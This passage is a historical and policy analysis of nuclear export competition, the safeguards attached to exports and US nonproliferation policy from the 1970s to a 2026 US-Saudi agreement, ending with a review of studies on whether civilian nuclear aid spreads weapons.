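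The negotiators classified explosions by location and did not try to define a peaceful device. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* acknowledges that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of peaceful devices and that of weapons. The treaty covered every explosion outside the declared weapons test sites, and any test to develop a device had to take place inside them. The parties could exchange data, measure the shock wave in the borehole and send inspectors to the site. They could use these measures to check an explosion's size, but not to find out what its designers had learned.

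The protocol also required a minimum burial depth, in metres, of 30 × yield^(1/3.4), with the yield in kilotons. For Chagan, the minimum would have been about 128 metres, and engineers had buried it at 178. Chagan, which spread debris to Japan, would therefore have met both the depth and yield limits, but it would have violated the separate ban on fallout abroad, which the treaty reaffirmed. The 1976 treaty took effect only in December 1990, after both programs had ended.

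The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion". China had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions. It settled for a clause allowing a review conference, ten years after the treaty takes effect, to consider them if every party agrees and the explosions bring no military benefit. In 2000, NPT members declared that they would interpret Article V in light of the test ban. The treaty is still not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. But no government has announced a peaceful nuclear explosion since the last Soviet one in September 1988.

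## Competition among suppliers and weaker conditions on exports

The superpowers could refuse to supply nuclear explosives for digging canals and stimulating gas wells because no other government offered them, but several countries sold reactors. By the early 1970s, a country that disliked American terms could turn to Canada, Britain, France or West Germany, and the last two were also willing to sell plants that could make bomb material.

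### The end of the American lead

Britain competed with the United States from early on. By early 1965, the five American power reactors able to run abroad had a combined electrical capacity of about 450 megawatts, and the two that Britain had sold, to Italy and Japan, had about 360. The British reactors and those that Canada sold to India and Pakistan ran on natural uranium, so their owners did not need American enriched fuel. Argentina also wanted to avoid depending on that fuel, and in 1968 it ordered a natural-uranium power station from the West German company Siemens.

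The table counts the power reactors that foreign suppliers had built or begun to build in Asia (except Japan), Africa and Latin America.

| End of year | American | Canadian | West German | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1970 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1976 | about 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The American share of this small market fell from two thirds to one third and then recovered to about half. Four of the ten American reactors were in Taiwan, which relied on the United States for its defence. Iran bought German reactors instead, and South Africa bought French ones.

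Exports mattered more as orders at home fell. *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all* (Gall, 1976) reports that American utilities ordered only 7 nuclear plants in 1975, while customers elsewhere ordered 18. It quotes a consultants' study for the AEC that described many early plants as "loss leaders", sold below cost with the help of government loans. West Germany gave Argentina a five-year interest-free loan, and France lent Spain 90% of the price of a reactor. The American loan for Tarapur was $74 million at 0.75% interest, repayable over 30 years after a ten-year grace period. If India would otherwise have paid 6%, these terms were equivalent to a grant of about two thirds of the loan.

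The United States still had a great advantage as almost the only Western seller of enriched uranium, but it damaged its own position. In July 1974 the AEC stopped signing new fuel contracts because expected demand exceeded the capacity of its three enrichment plants. It also made its commitments to 45 foreign reactors conditional, including those to ten reactors in West Germany and two in Brazil.

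### West Germany's package for Brazil

Brazil had bought its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse and was discussing buying more. A Westinghouse spokesman said the company thought it had the business "pretty well" locked up until Washington refused firm fuel contracts. Gall doubts the sale was that certain. But the refusal gave Brazil a good public reason to want its own enrichment plant, and the Wilson Center finds that it convinced Brazilian officials the United States was unreliable. The officials also argued that Brazil would soon have dammed all the useful rivers near its big cities.

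Bandarra (2021), drawing on German and Brazilian archives in *From Bonn with love*, recounts that Brazil's first talks with France failed partly because the French gave no clear answer, and that West Germany then joined in three-way talks. On 27 June 1975 Brazil and West Germany signed an agreement for up to eight reactors over 15 years, an enrichment plant, a reprocessing plant, training and a joint search for uranium. Bandarra values the agreement at 12 billion marks, or about $5 billion at the time, while Gall gives $2 billion to $8 billion, depending on how many reactors Brazil bought. German banks agreed to lend $1 billion for the first two reactors.

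West Germany seems to have won the Brazilian contract because it offered an enrichment plant, which American companies could not legally do. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) quotes a 1983 CIA report that gave this offer as the main reason Brazil chose West Germany.

The inspection terms were stricter than those of earlier sales. IAEA safeguards would cover the German equipment, everything made with it, and any other plant that Brazil built with German know-how. But Brazil did not have to join the NPT or open the rest of its nuclear work to inspection. A semi-official commentary in the Brazilian press argued that the country could still develop nuclear explosives with its own technology, drawing on what its technicians had learned from the Germans. Inspectors would probably have struggled to prove which knowledge came from Germany.

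American officials doubted the economic case for reprocessing. In March 1975 Fred Iklé, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reminded the West German ambassador that the United States had more than fifty reactors and no operating reprocessing plant, according to the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*.

Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's government wanted jobs and exports during a recession, and Kraftwerk Union, the company that would build the reactors, employed 13,000 people. Brazil had wanted centrifuges from Urenco, but West Germany's partners in that company, Britain and the Netherlands, vetoed the export. West Germany instead offered the "jet nozzle", an experimental enrichment method that sends uranium gas at high speed around a tight curve so that the heavier atoms drift outward. According to Bandarra, West Germany hoped that Brazil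 would pay to develop the method on an industrial scale. The method used enormous amounts of electricity, and Peter Hermes, the chief German negotiator, thought this inefficiency would make it hard to misuse, but South Africa later made uranium for bombs with a related process.

Of the eight planned reactors, only Angra 2 has been finished, and it first supplied power in 2000. The jet nozzle never became commercial, and Brazil never built the reprocessing plant. Its navy developed centrifuges in a secret program that the German safeguards did not cover. The treaty remained in force after German reunification and, according to DW, even after Germany closed its own last reactors in 2023.

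### French reprocessing plants for Pakistan and South Korea

Both French plants were to come from SGN, an engineering company that grew out of Saint-Gobain, the supplier of Israel's reprocessing plant. Pakistan began talks in 1973 and signed a contract in October 1974, for a price usually given as about $150 million. The plant was to process 100 tonnes of used fuel a year. Pakistan's declared purpose was to recover plutonium as fuel for the two dozen power stations it planned to build by 2000. It had one, at Karachi, which at half its capacity would have used about

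430 megawatts of heat × 365 days × 0.5 ÷ 7,000 megawatt-days per tonne ≈ 11 tonnes a year

The plant was about nine times too large for the reactor it would have served, and it made sense only if Pakistan built most of the other stations, of which it has built six so far.

In March 1976 Pakistan accepted IAEA safeguards on the plant and any similar one it built in the next 20 years. Its other nuclear work remained uninspected. Under American pressure, France then proposed a different process whose product would contain uranium as well as plutonium and be harder to use in a bomb. Pakistan refused, and France cancelled the sale in 1978. By most accounts SGN had already handed over most of the drawings. Cleary quotes an American intelligence judgment from that year that losing the plant would "sharply diminish" the odds of an explosive program. The judgment proved wrong because Pakistan was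 already working on centrifuges.

South Korea ordered a much smaller and cheaper pilot plant in 1975. It would reportedly have separated about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, or two and a half significant quantities. South Korean officials presented it as a step towards making their own reactor fuel. But their first power reactor did not run until 1977, so they had almost no used fuel to process. According to Cleary, President Park Chung-hee had decided in December 1974 to pursue nuclear weapons in secret, because he feared that American troops would leave.

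South Korea was on paper the safer customer, since it ratified the NPT in April 1975 and so had to accept full-scope safeguards, but the sale collapsed within a year. Gheorghe (*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, 2019) shows that France agreed to withdraw if someone compensated it, and that Canada threatened to withhold its own reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant. Cleary dates the cancellation to December 1975, while Gheorghe sees the first signs of retreat in January 1976.

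### Why each seller gains by asking for less

A small calculation shows why sellers find it hard to hold firm. Suppose that n sellers compete for a contract worth V in profit. If any of them offers lax terms, all of them bear a cost c, because one more country might get the bomb. When everyone insists on strict terms, each seller wins one contract in n and expects V/n. A seller that relaxes its terms alone wins every time and earns V − c. Relaxing therefore pays whenever

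c < V × (1 − 1/n)

With two sellers, a seller gains by being the first to relax its terms only if the resulting harm to it, c, is less than half the total profit. With five, the harm need only be less than four fifths of the profit, so even sellers who take the danger seriously are tempted. Once one seller has relaxed its terms, the others suffer the harm anyway and lose nothing more by doing the same. All the sellers then share the same contracts as before, and each is worse off by c.

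Secretary of State Henry Kissinger feared that if West Germany dropped the Brazilian deal, "Paris would step in". In late 1977 West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt wanted the Dutch to approve the fuel supply, warning that Brazil might otherwise turn to the United States or France. The United States was by then trying to stop sales of enrichment plants, so at least the part of his warning about the United States was a bargaining point. In 1975, *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy* raised a related worry that the Brazilian sale would set the standard for others before the suppliers could agree on common rules.

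Compensation works because it reduces what a seller gains by going ahead with an export. Paying France to give up a pilot plant was affordable, but nobody offered to compensate West Germany for giving up a contract worth billions.

### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

Gheorghe uses this logic to explain why few countries have the bomb. Buyers play suppliers off against each other to get better prices, products and terms. Great powers, which she calls "thwarters", try to stop this by organising suppliers into a cartel. They succeed when there are few great powers and their rivalry is mild. She therefore expects the bomb to have spread quickly until 1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals, more slowly during the later Cold War, and hardly at all once the United States was the only great power.

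Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. The suppliers began to coordinate in 1975, and sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply. Of the ten countries that have ever had nuclear weapons, seven got them by 1974, Pakistan and South Africa got them between 1975 and 1990, and North Korea got them later.

The dates fit the theory, but most of the seven countries counted do not support it. The United States had nobody to buy from, and the Soviet Union and Britain got their bombs before there was much of a market. China received its plants from an ally that was not competing for a contract. That leaves India, Israel and perhaps France, too few to establish a trend.

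India is her main example of a buyer exploiting competition. Bhabha kept several governments interested, and Canada gave India the Cirus reactor on terms that Canadian diplomats regretted. But at Tarapur in 1963 India accepted the inspection that the US Congress demanded, although the superpowers were still rivals and France had refused to join the other sellers in insisting on inspection.

The British and Dutch veto on centrifuges for Brazil shows that sellers could also restrict exports together without a great power organising them, although a Brazilian official believed the United States had inspired it. Urenco's treaty required all three partners to consent, so West Germany could not sell alone. The Dutch held out longest, at first refusing even to supply enriched uranium unless Brazil joined the NPT. They also feared US retaliation against their own enrichment plant. But the veto changed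 only which technology Brazil received.

South Korea is the clearest success, and Gheorghe credits the suppliers' cartel. But by her dates, France had agreed to withdraw in 1975, before the cartel adopted its guidelines in January 1976. Cleary gives more weight to South Korea's dependence on American troops, trade and loans. Both matter, because a less dependent buyer would have looked for another seller, and South Korea would have found few if it had looked.

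The publisher's description of Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom* lists Iraq among the latecomers who met "a coordinated wall of supplier discipline". That fits the 1990s better than earlier years. Italy agreed to sell Iraq laboratories in 1978, and France delivered highly enriched uranium to Iraq in 1980, when both suppliers already belonged to the suppliers' group.

### Suppliers with security motives

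The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues that strategy matters more than commerce in explaining civilian nuclear cooperation. Fuhrmann (2009), *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, tested three motives using more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that governments help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies help other democracies. Concern about the spread of weapons explained very little. His dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, also tested whether new suppliers behave differently from established ones and whether oil producers receive more help. It found no statistically significant support for either idea.

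The American reactors in Taiwan and much of the superpowers' aid in the 1950s fit Fuhrmann's argument well, but the sale to Brazil does not. Brazil was a military dictatorship that had no alliance with West Germany and shared no enemy with it, apart from a general opposition to communism. France also had little strategic interest in South Korea. Counting agreements is also an imperfect way to measure nuclear cooperation, since a promise to exchange scientists counts as much as a contract for a reprocessing plant.

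Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) covers only sensitive assistance and likewise concludes that the supplier's strategic position matters most. He argues that suppliers are more willing to sell to countries where they have little power to lose. The United States had troops in South Korea and commitments across Asia, so a South Korean bomb would have hurt its position greatly but France's hardly at all.

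Kroenig's argument makes the calculation above more realistic by letting c differ from one seller to another. Commercial rivalry explains why sellers were tempted to weaken their export conditions, and strategy helps explain which of them did. In West Germany's deal with Brazil, the danger was remote and the profit large.

### What the NPT changed for sellers

Article III of the NPT forbids members to export nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material involved. This made uninspected sales like that of the Cirus reactor unlawful for members. But a buyer outside the treaty needed safeguards only on what it imported. The treaty also did not forbid the sale of enrichment or reprocessing plants, and sellers could justify such sales by citing its promise to share civilian technology.

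West German companies saw commercial advantages in signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Bandarra, the industry magazine *Atomwirtschaft* argued in 1969 that delaying signature would hurt German competitiveness far more than signing, because other countries might restrict their trade with West Germany. West Germany ratified the treaty in May 1975, eight weeks before it signed its nuclear deal with Brazil. Gerhard Flämig, a member of parliament from Schmidt's party, saw the deal as the exercise of a right under the treaty, and thought joining would have been pointless without that right.

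France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Charles de Gaulle's government objected that it restricted countries without nuclear weapons but let the superpowers keep theirs. When the United Nations General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968, France abstained, but its delegate promised that it would behave exactly as members did. Its contracts with Pakistan and South Korea kept to the letter of that promise because both included IAEA safeguards, and membership would not have prevented either sale.

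The French objection became much weaker when the Cold War ended and the superpowers began to cut their arsenals. In June 1991, a few months after the Gulf War, President François Mitterrand announced that France would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China joined in March 1992 and France on 3 August, which brought all five recognised nuclear-weapon states into the treaty.

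## The American retreat after 1974

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test, but the United States reacted mildly at first. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger kept the official statement low-key, reasoning that public criticism would not undo the explosion. About a month after the test, President Richard Nixon offered power reactors to Egypt and Israel. That September, India promised to use the American fuel at its Tarapur power station, and the plutonium formed in it, only for the station's needs, and deliveries continued.

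The test and the offer alarmed Congress. In October 1974 it gave itself the power to reject agreements for cooperation on larger reactors by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto.

President Gerald Ford, who took office in August 1974, preferred to work with the other sellers. In April 1975 his government convened talks in London with six other supplier states. By January 1976 the seven had agreed to export only under IAEA safeguards and to buyers who pledged not to use the exports for nuclear explosives. They promised no more than restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants.

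Congress used foreign aid to apply stronger pressure. Senator Stuart Symington's amendment of June 1976 cut economic and military aid to any country that bought or sold enrichment or reprocessing equipment, unless the plant was under multinational management and the buyer accepted full-scope safeguards. Senator John Glenn's amendment of 1977 removed the safeguards exception for reprocessing and added a penalty for any additional country that exploded a nuclear device. France and West Germany received no American aid, so in practice only the buyers risked losing it.

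The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1977 over the French reprocessing plant and again in April 1979 over Pakistan's centrifuges. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help. In 1981 Congress let President Ronald Reagan waive the Symington amendment, and he offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years.

### Ford's and Carter's decisions on plutonium

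Glenn and Senator Charles Percy also wanted a stricter export law, and Kissinger testified against their bill. White House staff warned in 1976 that the government's responses so far had been "piecemeal and largely defensive" (*Paper Prepared by the Domestic Council and National Security Council Staffs*, published by the State Department). Jimmy Carter, the Democratic candidate for president, was already campaigning on the issue. According to *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* (2002), opposing reprocessing let Carter appeal to antinuclear environmentalists while assuring the industry that he still accepted its reactors.

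According to the State Department's published records, Ford's advisers told him that reprocessing would be useful but not crucial to nuclear power for the next 10 to 20 years. They also noted that opponents of nuclear power were exploiting the uncertainty about reprocessing. On 28 October 1976, five days before the election, Ford announced in his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976) that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as a "necessary and inevitable step". He delayed reprocessing at home and asked all nations to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. The United States would make binding commitments to supply fuel to countries that gave up such plants, and might exchange fresh fuel for their used fuel.

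Ford also wanted to keep studying a few multinational fuel centres. Kissinger supported the idea in public, but Cleary reports that in private he called it a "fraud", because a host country could expel its foreign partner and keep the plant. If the supplier had other interests in the country, it might not even protest.

Carter won the election and went further. In *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (Carter, 1977), he deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal money for a nearly complete plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. He slowed the breeder reactor program, which was supposed to burn the plutonium, and kept the embargo on enrichment and reprocessing exports. He also promised to expand American enrichment so that foreign customers could rely on it.

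Barnwell shows why inspection alone did not reassure him. Its owners had designed it to reprocess 1,500 tonnes of used fuel a year. Used power-reactor fuel is about 0.9% plutonium, so the plant would have separated about 13.5 tonnes of plutonium annually. A 1% accounting error would have been 135 kilograms, nearly 17 significant quantities.

Carter said he did not want to stop countries such as France and Germany from using the reprocessing plants they had, though he would urge them not to sell any, according to Papers Past's *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*. Twenty years later Keeny argued in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that events had "dramatically demonstrated the wisdom" of Carter's decision against reprocessing. He has a good case on cost, because uranium stayed cheap and commercial breeders never took off. But most of the countries that already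 reprocessed carried on despite the American example.

### The 1978 Act and existing customers

Carter's own export bill required full-scope safeguards only in new agreements. He warned Congress that some rival proposals could force an immediate halt to exports and damage relations with allies. Congress's auditors at GAO called his strategy generally constructive in *An Evaluation of the Administration's Proposed Nuclear Non-Proliferation Strategy* (1977), but complained that its plans for international safeguards did not cover matters such as financing.

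The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed on 10 March 1978, was a compromise. It gave existing customers about two years to accept full-scope safeguards or lose American nuclear exports. It also required the government to seek new terms in old agreements, including an American veto on reprocessing. The president could make exceptions, but Congress could overturn them. Ford had warned in 1976 that foreign customers feared arbitrary new controls long after they had signed their contracts.

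Japan was the first country affected by the policy. Its reprocessing plant at Tokai, designed by the French company SGN, was ready to start in 1977, but Japan needed American consent to reprocess the fuel because it had come from the United States. Japanese officials asked why an NPT member with almost no energy resources should give up reprocessing when Germany could continue. After months of talks, Carter's government agreed to let the plant process up to 99 tonnes over two years, and later extended the permission. In 1988 a new agreement gave Japan advance consent for thirty years.

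The Europeans had a stronger position. The old agreement with Euratom gave Washington no veto over reprocessing, and the Europeans saw no reason to grant one. In the spring of 1978 Euratom missed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act's deadline for agreeing to negotiate, and American exports stopped for about three months. Every president from Carter to Bill Clinton then signed yearly exemptions to keep trade going during the negotiations, until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

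Carter had also proposed an international study of safer fuel cycles. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation began in October 1977 with about 40 countries and finished in February 1980. The participants found no fuel cycle whose technology alone would remove the danger of weapons spreading, and concluded that the problem was mainly political. Supporters of reprocessing took this as a defence of their plans, though the study had also failed to show that most countries urgently needed plutonium fuel for economic reasons.

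The United States also made little progress on its promise of reliable fuel. Carter (1979), in *Initial Fuel Assurances Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report*, described stockpiles of 2 to 10 million units of separative work, costing roughly half a billion to more than two billion dollars. A large power reactor uses around 120,000 units a year, so the stockpile would have supplied about 17 to 80 reactors for a year. The United States did not build it. In 2019 the IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for one reactor core. Cleary thinks such schemes took so long because most countries can already buy fuel easily on the market.

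### Tarapur's fuel

Under the 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply Tarapur's fuel for thirty years, and India had promised to use no other enriched fuel there. India refused full-scope safeguards and argued that the United States could not change a contract by passing a law. Indira Gandhi had made much the same argument to Canada in 1971.

In April 1978 the NRC, which licensed nuclear exports, split evenly over a shipment to Tarapur. Carter authorized the shipment by executive order on 27 April, seven weeks after signing the Act. In his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India* (Carter, 1978), he linked the shipment to continuing talks about full-scope safeguards and repeated his doubt that the Constitution let Congress overturn his decisions by votes he could not veto.

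The NRC unanimously rejected two further shipments in 1980, after the two years had run out. Carter overruled it again. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the Senate supported Carter 48 to 46, and stopping them required both houses.

Carter could not easily cut off the fuel because supplying it gave him a means of restraining India. Indian officials suggested that if deliveries stopped, they would be free to reprocess the used fuel and end inspection at the station. Withholding fuel would punish India for its work at other sites, but the United States would risk losing control over the only site where it had any. In 1982 Reagan and Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel and inspection would continue. India never accepted full-scope safeguards, and the change of supplier did it little harm.

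### Pressure on Taiwan and South Korea

In 1973 Taiwan started a heavy-water reactor supplied by Canada. It had the same power as India's Cirus reactor, so it could make about a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and Taiwanese scientists were building a small laboratory to separate the plutonium. IAEA inspectors checked the reactor, but American intelligence suspected a weapons program.

American officials demanded an end to reprocessing, and in September 1976 Taiwan promised to comply. The next month, President Ford welcomed the decisions of Taiwan and South Korea to give up reprocessing. But in 1977 Washington made Taiwan close the laboratory and shut the reactor for a time. Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons against China and for fuel for the American power reactors it was building.

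Taiwan secretly resumed its nuclear weapons work during the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States with evidence. The United States had the reactor shut down permanently that year and began taking back its heavy water. The case supports the view that American pressure could end a weapons program, but ending Taiwan's took more than a decade and relied on an informant inside the institute.

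The American ambassador told South Korea that its planned French reprocessing plant could harm the whole relationship with Washington, including a loan for the country's second American power reactor. In May 1976, after France had withdrawn from the deal, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review all its ties if Seoul insisted on nuclear weapons. Carter weakened this pressure in 1977 by announcing that American ground troops would leave South Korea. Fear of such a withdrawal had led President Park towards a bomb, and Carter suspended the plan only in 1979. South Korean scientists later made tiny amounts of plutonium and enriched uranium in undeclared experiments, which the government disclosed in 2004.

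### What the pressure stopped

| Country | Main American pressure | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | Reactor fuel, arms | Program ended in 1988 |
| South Korea | Troops, loans | French plant cancelled, small experiments later |
| Pakistan | Aid cuts, pressure on France | French sale ended, centrifuge program continued |
| Brazil | Pressure on West Germany | German plants failed, navy built centrifuges |
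| Argentina | End of HEU supply | Enrichment plant announced in 1983 |
| India | Limits on Tarapur's fuel | Weapons program continued |
| Japan | Consent to reprocess | Reprocessing continued |

Argentina is the best example of a cut-off that backfired, because its officials cited the American refusal to supply research-reactor fuel as a reason to enrich uranium themselves. South Africa also lost American fuel for its SAFARI-1 reactor and by the early 1980s was making its own, but it had begun its enrichment plant well before the cut-off.

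Cleary finds that governments gave up fuel-making mainly when they considered their relationship with Washington vital and believed the plants would endanger it. The table supports this finding. Taiwan and South Korea depended on the United States for their defence, while Brazil and India did not. Pakistan became so useful to the United States that Washington was unwilling to punish it.

The American share of the reactor market seems to have mattered less to Washington's influence than whether a country could replace American fuel. American designs had once outsold foreign ones by two to one, according to the NRC, but President Ford said in 1976 that the United States supplied less than half of reactor exports. Washington still stopped weapons-related work in Taiwan and South Korea after losing its lead. It lost the most influence over countries that could replace its fuel, as India did with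 fuel from France. The market has since moved much further from American designs. The International Energy Agency counted 52 reactors that began construction between 2017 and the end of 2024, of which 48 were of Chinese or Russian design.

### The exception for India and the "gold standard"

In 2005 President George W. Bush offered to reopen civilian nuclear trade with India, which had tested weapons again in 1998. Congress exempted India from the full-scope requirement in 2006, and the suppliers' group waived its own 1992 rule in September 2008. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, kept the other eight for its own purposes and closed Cirus in 2010.

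Supporters said the U.S.-India nuclear deal brought inspectors into more Indian reactors and strengthened a partner against China. Critics answered that imported uranium would free India's own scarce supply for weapons. Moore (2014) added in *Statement Submitted to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* that China and Pakistan could cite the deal as a precedent for their own trade. China had been selling Pakistan reactors since the early 1990s, so the precedent gave it more of an excuse than a motive. India has gained foreign uranium from the deal, but nobody has yet built an American reactor there under it.

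American policy became stricter elsewhere at almost the same time. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates made a legally binding commitment not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and the United States could end cooperation and demand its exports back if the Emirates broke it. Officials called this the "gold standard", and Taiwan accepted a similar ban in 2014. Moore, a former Senate committee aide, wanted the same ban for Vietnam, but Vietnam's agreement had no binding one. He conceded that the Emirates had found the choice easy because their own law already ruled out such plants.

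The Emirates bought their reactors from South Korea, but the Korean design contained American technology. The seller therefore needed American export approval, and Washington obtained its strictest terms in this sale.

### Saudi Arabia and the new export drive

Saudi Arabia wants to enrich its own uranium, and years of talks with the United States stalled partly over that demand. The two governments signed a 30-year agreement on 22 July 2026. They will study for two years whether enrichment in the kingdom makes sense, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) reports that the study must also weigh the risk of proliferation, and that Saudi Arabia may not enrich uranium beyond 5% without a further study and American consent. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement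 for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) stresses that the text allows a path to 20% enrichment.

To enrich uranium to 90%, a plant starting with 5% material must remove about five times as much uranium-238 as one starting with 20% material, for the same amount of uranium-235.

The dispute over inspection is sharper. Saudi Arabia refused the Additional Protocol, the wider IAEA inspection regime that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret program, but accepted parts of it in a bilateral agreement. The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns* reports that the IAEA will carry out the bilateral inspections and that its director general, Rafael Grossi, considers them satisfactory. Before the text was public, Bronson (2026) had worried in *What the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal Means for Global Nonproliferation* that the agency would have no role.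 However, inspectors may visit only "covered sites", and Iraq and Iran hid their work at undeclared sites.

War on the Rocks replies that the IAEA can demand a special inspection anywhere, and that it reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 under an ordinary safeguards agreement. This is only partly reassuring, because North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and Iran was applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily while inspectors uncovered much of its program. Saudi leaders have also said they would seek nuclear weapons if Iran got them. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment from September 2026 that Riyadh has not ruled out seeking them.

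Secretary of State Marco Rubio defends the agreement partly by arguing that it keeps China and Russia out of the Saudi program. West Germany made a similar argument for its sale to Brazil. Rubio's is stronger, since Russia and China do have reactors to sell, but the United States could use it to justify weaker terms for almost any customer. The Emirates may already have grounds to renegotiate, because Bronson notes that their agreement allows it if a neighbour gets better terms.

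Congress has less power to stop the Saudi nuclear deal than it would have had in 1978. The Supreme Court confirmed Carter's constitutional doubts in 1983, and since 1985 Congress has had to use a resolution that the president can veto. In early December 2026 the Senate was preparing to vote on one, and the review period was due to end on 13 December, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). President Donald Trump says the deal also depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but the text does not include that condition.

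The agreement is part of a wider campaign. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to seek at least 19 more agreements for cooperation by the end of 2028, in addition to the 26 in force, according to MIT Center for International Studies' *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*. In September a bipartisan task force also recommended reviving nuclear exports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Urgent need for revitalized strategy to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2025). That month *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025) called for revising Eisenhower's terms. In November Washington announced that it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, where it had opposed a pilot reprocessing plant fifty years earlier.

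## Does civilian nuclear aid spread the bomb?

Congress, Ford and Carter tightened American export rules in the 1970s because they believed civilian nuclear aid helped countries build bombs. The table compares the main recipients, including several that never tried to build a bomb.

| Recipient | Main aid | Safeguards on that aid | Source of bomb material | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
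| India | Canadian reactor, American heavy water | Promise of peaceful use, no inspection | Plutonium from the Canadian reactor | Test in 1974 |
| China | Soviet research reactor and enrichment machines | None | HEU from the Soviet-equipped plant | Test in 1964 |
| Israel | American pool reactor | American, later IAEA | Plutonium from a French-supplied reactor | Weapons by 1967, never declared |
| Pakistan | American pool reactor, Canadian power station | IAEA | HEU from uninspected centrifuges | Tests in 1998 |
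| South Africa | American research reactor | American, later IAEA | HEU from its own uninspected plant | Six bombs, later dismantled |
| North Korea | Soviet research reactor | IAEA from 1977 | Plutonium from a home-built reactor | Test in 2006 |
| Iraq | Soviet and French research reactors | IAEA | None produced | Program ended after the 1991 war |
| Iran | American research reactor | IAEA | Centrifuges of Pakistani origin, no known weapon-grade uranium | No known bomb |
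| Libya | Soviet research reactor | IAEA | None produced | Program given up in 2003 |
| Taiwan | Canadian research reactor, American power reactors | IAEA | None in quantity | Program ended in 1988 |
| South Korea | American research and power reactors | IAEA | None in quantity | Program ended in the 1970s |
| Sweden | American heavy water and fuel | American, later IAEA | None | Considered a bomb, gave up in the 1960s |
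| Japan | British and American power reactors | IAEA | None, despite a large plutonium stock | Never pursued a bomb |
| Hungary | Soviet research and power reactors | IAEA, used power-reactor fuel returned | None | Never pursued a bomb |
| Turkey, Indonesia | American research reactors | American, later IAEA | None | Never pursued a bomb |

India is the only country in the table that made its bomb material in a reactor it had received as civilian aid. China's uranium came from Soviet machines, but Moscow almost certainly knew they were for making a bomb. Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea used plants outside their civilian agreements. The table leaves out training, which is hard to trace to any particular bomb.

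The table also has too few countries that never sought a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) lists 28 countries that had a power reactor running or under construction at some time before 2010 and did not pursue weapons. But seven inherited their reactors when the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia broke up, four never finished building one, and four others, including Sweden, seriously considered a bomb. That leaves 13 countries that built and ran power reactors and showed little interest in weapons. Eleven of those were allies of the United States or the Soviet Union, so superpower protection may explain their restraint better than anything about their reactors.

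### Four definitions of aid

The statistical studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses the broadest definition of nuclear assistance, covering more than 2,000 cooperation agreements. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons program and to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. In his account, even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raises the risk, and he concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

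Civilian nuclear aid may spread the bomb by making it cheaper to build. A government that already has a reactor and trained physicists may decide to build a bomb in response to a threat that would not have persuaded it to start from nothing.

An agreement is a loose measure of aid, however. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, including New Zealand, Uruguay and Luxembourg, signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann's later book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012), separates agreements by type and still finds that nuclear energy agreements were associated with a higher likelihood of pursuing weapons.

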